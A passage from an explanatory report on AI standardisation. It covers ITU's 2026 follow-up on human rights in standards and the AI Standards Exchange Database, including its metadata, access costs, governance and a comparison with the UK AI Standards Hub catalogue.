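- 33% said their group had some process or discussion to address the subject

People interested in human rights were probably more likely to reply, so the first figure may be too high. The leaders surveyed also chose from a list of things that would help them. Examples of good practice from other organizations were the most popular choice, at 79%, while only 10% chose accountability mechanisms.

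ITU-T's security study group revised one proposal with potentially harmful language after experts commented on it, but the group has no formal procedure to ensure this happens, so the outcome can depend on who attends.

It is less clear whether attention to human rights makes standards slower to write. Speed is already a concern. Onoe (2026) wrote in *AI for Good 2026*, a review of ITU's summit that year, that AI agents are moving very fast and "standards need to keep pace". According to ITU's comparative study, a badly handled debate about rights could slow or block a standard. Participants at the Geneva workshop did not settle the question, and some doubted that a delay would necessarily be bad.

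OHCHR has since replied that human rights "do not slow down standardisation" and improve the process by adding safeguards, but its presentation gave no data for this. Some may come from ETSI, which planned to pilot its procedure and wanted to keep it to three or four short checks.

### What happened in 2026

ITU reported on the summit at TSAG's meeting of 26–30 January 2026. The agenda listed the Seoul Statement "for information", and the TSB Director's report gave members the text, the attendance and an outline of the programme. The report proposed no steps to carry out the commitments.

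At the same meeting, members debated a checklist for assessing how ITU-T's standards might affect human rights, as a practical way to act on the second commitment. All 27 EU countries, the EU itself, Georgia, Montenegro and Ukraine had proposed it. Members discussed the idea at length but did not agree to develop a checklist, according to ITU's *(Draft) Report of the meeting of WP1/TSAG* (2026). Some delegations supported it, while others said ITU-T should keep to its technical mandate and leave human rights assessments to states or other UN bodies. Participants also raised the extra work for study groups and the political risks, and nobody was sure what the checklist would contain. One suggestion was to start from ETSI's version, but ETSI's board had only recently approved it and nobody had tested it.

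In the Seoul Statement, ITU's officers made a promise that only ITU's members could carry out. Less than two months later, the members could not agree on one of the simpler ways to do so.

The chair of the discussion invited the supporters to come back with concrete questions and said delegations could also take the matter to ITU's Council or the Plenipotentiary Conference. The text from Doha is restricted, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers the subject.

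The idea has survived as a proposal for guidelines. By July 2026 TSAG's group on working methods was discussing a draft with 15 screening questions, according to OHCHR. Committees would consider human rights before they start work on a standard, when a draft is available, and before adoption. The draft guidelines also provide for a paragraph on human rights considerations. They build on an ITU guide to accessibility, which may make them easier for sceptical members to accept.

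OHCHR was still asking for comments in July, and the group's next scheduled meeting is on 15 December 2026. If members adopt the guidelines, the Seoul Statement will deserve only part of the credit, because TSAG had already asked for further work on human rights in May 2025.

There is less public evidence of follow-up at ISO and IEC. Before the summit, people at ISO were discussing checklists and pilot projects on AI safety or multimedia authenticity, and IEC was also considering pilots. Neither organization appears to have published results. ITPro reported shortly after the summit that the three bodies also planned to draft standards on storing sensitive data and to look at election interference.

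No third summit seems to have taken place in 2026, and the three bodies do not appear to have announced one. In his July review, Onoe mentioned the standards database and ITU's partnerships with other standards bodies, but neither the Seoul Statement nor another summit. The three bodies announced the Seoul summit almost 14 months ahead, so with the same notice they would have announced a December 2027 summit by now.

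## The AI Standards Exchange Database

The AI Standards Exchange Database, which ITU leads under WSC, is an online catalogue of AI standards from several organizations. Without a shared catalogue, people have to search each publisher's list, and these lists can be hard to read. ISO's list for SC 42, for example, mixes published and unfinished documents and marks their progress with codes, such as 60.60 for a published standard and 50.00 for a draft close to its final vote. Several entries on big data don't mention AI in their titles, so a title search for "artificial intelligence" would miss them.

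The UK's AI Standards Hub heard similar complaints at workshops with over 140 people from industry, government and elsewhere. According to the hub's *Introduction to the AI Standards Database*, participants struggled to find out which standards existed or were in development, and which ones applied to their sector or to a problem such as bias. The hub built a catalogue in response, well before ITU did.

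### From New Delhi to Geneva

IEC, ISO and ITU proposed the database at the New Delhi summit in October 2024 and aimed to set it up by 2025. ITU built it with the UK hub and two other standards organizations, IEEE (a professional association of engineers) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical protocols.

The idea of an "AI Standards Exchange" seems to come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the report by the UN's advisory body on AI. IEEE (2025) credits that report, while ITU credits the Global Digital Compact, but paragraph 58 of the Compact only calls on standards bodies to collaborate. The advisory body wanted the exchange to keep a register of definitions and standards, debate and evaluate the standards, and identify where new ones are needed. The database does much of the first task, but the other two need people to meet and argue about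 the contents.

Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of ITU's standardization bureau, presented the database on 11 July 2025 at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. He called it "a real fast-track operation", since the work had taken about nine months. The panel that followed was friendly but fairly realistic, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). IEEE's president, Kathleen Kramer, compared the enthusiasm to world peace, which everyone favours without knowing how to get there. Philippe Metzger of IEC called the database a "stepping stone" and said people would judge the standards bodies by real outcomes. (The transcript gives Metzger's words to the UK official Paul Gaskell, but the moderator thanks "Philippe" straight afterwards.)

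The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said the number of standards, some of which may overlap, often confuses governments and companies. He wanted standards bodies to meet regularly to discuss how people use their standards and to reduce the overlap. A catalogue can make overlap easier to see, but someone still has to persuade the committees involved to act on it.

### How a standard gets into the database

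The standards bodies supply the entries. Others can ask to join through an online form, according to ITU's *AI standards exchange database welcomes contributions*. IEC, ISO, ITU, IEEE and the IETF contributed at launch. By July 2026, Onoe also listed ETSI and its South Korean counterpart, TTA, as contributors.

Each entry has structured details (metadata) that people can search and filter. The most unusual field is the human activity that the AI system automates. This could help, for instance, a hospital manager who knows which task the software will take over but not which committee writes standards for it.

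The table shows the three groups of metadata and what each would probably contain for ISO/IEC TS 6254, a specification from SC 42 on explaining how AI systems reach their results.

| Group | Fields | Likely content for ISO/IEC TS 6254 |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Title, standards body, committee, abstract, type, date, status, link | ISO and IEC, SC 42, technical specification, published in 2025 |
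| AI use | Industry, human activity, application area, use cases | Little, because the document applies to AI in any industry |
| Other attributes | Whether it is open source, link to any code | Probably nothing |

The industry and activity fields in the second row seem to suit a standard on medical imaging better than the general standards that SC 42 mostly writes. Someone who filters by "health" could miss a general document on explainability that matters a lot to a hospital.

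### From a search to the publisher's page

At the launch, Jamoussi's colleague searched the database for standards on AI for health, used the filters and found three from IEEE. Jamoussi explained that users could then click on a standard to access it.

With ISO/IEC TS 6254, assuming the database lists it, a search would go roughly like this:

1. The user searches for "explainability" and can narrow the results to technical specifications.
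2. The record gives the abstract, the committee and the status, so the user can see that this is a finished document.
3. A link leads to the publisher's website, where the abstract is free. ISO normally also offers a free preview with the introduction, scope and definitions.
4. To read the rest, the user normally has to buy the document.

The United States has adopted the same text as a national document, which ANSI lists in its online shop. According to the free abstract there, the document describes ways to make AI systems' behaviour and results understandable to researchers, companies, policymakers and end users. It also covers which methods suit which purposes over a system's life. The abstract is enough to judge whether the document is relevant, but a developer would need the full text to apply it.

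An ITU-T Recommendation is usually much easier to get. For example, the user can download the full text of Y.3172, which covers machine learning in 5G and later networks, for free from ITU's website.

### Who should pay for standards

The database links to publications rather than storing them. According to ITU, each link leads to a page where the user can download the document or find out how to get it, which may mean buying it. ITU-T and the IETF give away most of their standards. ISO, IEC and IEEE sell most of theirs, though IEEE offers some of its AI ethics standards for free.

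Critics of paid access argue that people should not have to pay to read rules they are expected to follow. This argument is strongest when a law relies on a standard. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request by two non-profit groups for four European standards, mostly on toy safety. The European Commission had refused to release them, partly to protect the publisher's commercial interests. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because such standards form part of EU law. The ruling matters for AI because the EU's AI Act relies on the same kind of standard.

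Cost is also a problem for people who only want to compare standards. A small company may need to buy several documents before it knows which one applies, and a civil society group may want to check a standard without using it.

Publishers reply that sales help pay for developing and maintaining standards. National members also sell ISO and IEC standards, so free access would cut the income of the organizations that send experts to the committees. The publishers argue that without that money they would depend more on governments or large companies. They also defend their copyright. In late 2024, ISO and IEC took the European Commission to the EU's General Court over the release of standards.

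The publishers are right that someone has to pay for standards. ITU can give its standards away because states and companies pay for membership, and the IETF relies on sponsors, meeting fees and support from the Internet Society. Free standards are therefore possible, but ISO and IEC would need to replace a large source of income. The case for making standards free is much stronger for those that laws rely on.

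### What the total includes

The database had over 700 entries at launch. By late June 2026 it had more than 870, according to ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, and there seems to be no later figure. The database grew by roughly a quarter in a year, though some of the growth may have come from ETSI and TTA joining rather than from new standards.

The total includes drafts as well as published documents. It also covers several types of publication:

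- international and national standards
- technical specifications, reports and papers
- guides
- other publications

The database counts a technical report or a draft as one entry, the same as a finished standard that thousands of companies use. A technical report usually gives information without setting requirements, and a draft may change a lot or never be published.

If ITU entered all the AI standards that its deputy secretary-general counted in Seoul, they would make up around a third of the database, and most would be drafts. IEEE contributed over 100 standards at launch.

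The total also does not measure quality or adoption. The standards bodies choose what to submit, and ITU's description of the database gives no criteria for what counts as an AI standard. The metadata do not show how many companies follow a standard or which laws cite it. An increase from 700 to 870 therefore means more documents are easy to find, which is a useful but fairly modest achievement.

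### Who oversees it

ITU said in 2025 that it would set up a Coordination Committee of representatives from the contributing standards bodies. The committee would oversee the database's governance and updates, decide which metadata to require, and keep new contributions coming. At the launch, Jamoussi called it a steering committee.

In January 2026 ITU's secretariat gave TSAG a paper on the database "and its governance". According to ITU's agenda, members only had to note it. ITU does not seem to have announced who is on the committee. There is no public sign that the committee has met, though people outside ITU cannot check whether it has met privately.

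The plan also gives no seats to people who use the database. A regulator or small company would probably be the best judge of whether the categories make sense, while the standards bodies have an interest in making their own work visible.

The project also includes news about AI standards and access to training courses. At the launch, Jamoussi mentioned networking and said training would follow in 2026. By June 2026 ITU's page described the courses but no longer mentioned networking.

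### How it compares with the UK catalogue

The UK hub's catalogue grew from nearly 300 standards to more than 500 by May 2026, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Standards Database*. The catalogue is smaller than ITU's but more useful in some ways.

| | ITU's database | UK catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Size in mid-2026 | More than 870 | More than 500 |
| Sources | Seven named standards bodies | 15 bodies at its launch |
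| Ways to find a subject | Industry, human activity, application area, use case | Sector, application area, topics such as bias or privacy |
| Help with access | Link to the publisher | Link to the publisher, plus a filter for free standards |
| Help with taking part | None described | Filter for drafts open to public comment, alerts about changes |
| Legal status | None described | Whether the UK or EU formally recognizes the standard |

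The topic filter would help users find a document such as ISO/IEC TS 6254, since they could choose "explainability" without picking an industry. The UK hub also separates standards written for AI from those on related subjects such as data and IT governance. ITU's total would be easier to interpret if it were divided the same way.

The UK catalogue includes European standards from CEN and documents from Danish Standards and VDI, a German engineering association. CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act, but neither is among the contributors Onoe named. A company preparing for the Act could therefore search ITU's database and miss some of the most relevant documents.

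The UK catalogue has problems too. One entry, an Australian and New Zealand version of an ISO and IEC standard on digital transformation in outsourcing companies, is only loosely about AI. National versions can also make one text look like several standards. ITU's database could have the same problem if more national bodies join.

At the launch, Gaskell said the two projects could work closely together, and Jamoussi said the partners wanted to avoid duplicating work. But in late November 2026, the UK AI Standards Hub's website said it was in transition and would "reopen soon". The National Physical Laboratory and the British Standards Institution are taking over its leadership from the Alan Turing Institute, which is changing its mission.

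### Evidence of use, and gaps

There is slightly better evidence that people find the UK hub useful. At the launch, Gaskell said user feedback showed that the part of the hub containing its catalogue had improved people's awareness and understanding of AI standards. He was describing his own country's project and gave no figures. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), produced for the consultancy Oxford Information Labs, formally reviewed the hub's pilot. ITU does not seem to have published visitor numbers or a user survey for its database.

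A committee under China's industry ministry has released a similar catalogue, the Global AI Standards Database, with over 840 international and 200 Chinese standards, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. The SPCG's interactive map would add another. Several catalogues can be useful if they serve different people, but they also recreate some of the original problem because users have to choose which "one-stop" gateway to use.

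None of these catalogues can fill gaps in the standards themselves. A US survey found that standards on bias, the origin and history of data, and how people interact with AI were lacking, insufficient or fragmented, according to ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026). Searching ITU's database might help a committee spot such gaps, but if nothing turned up, the committee would still have to check whether no such standard exists or its publisher just hasn't joined.
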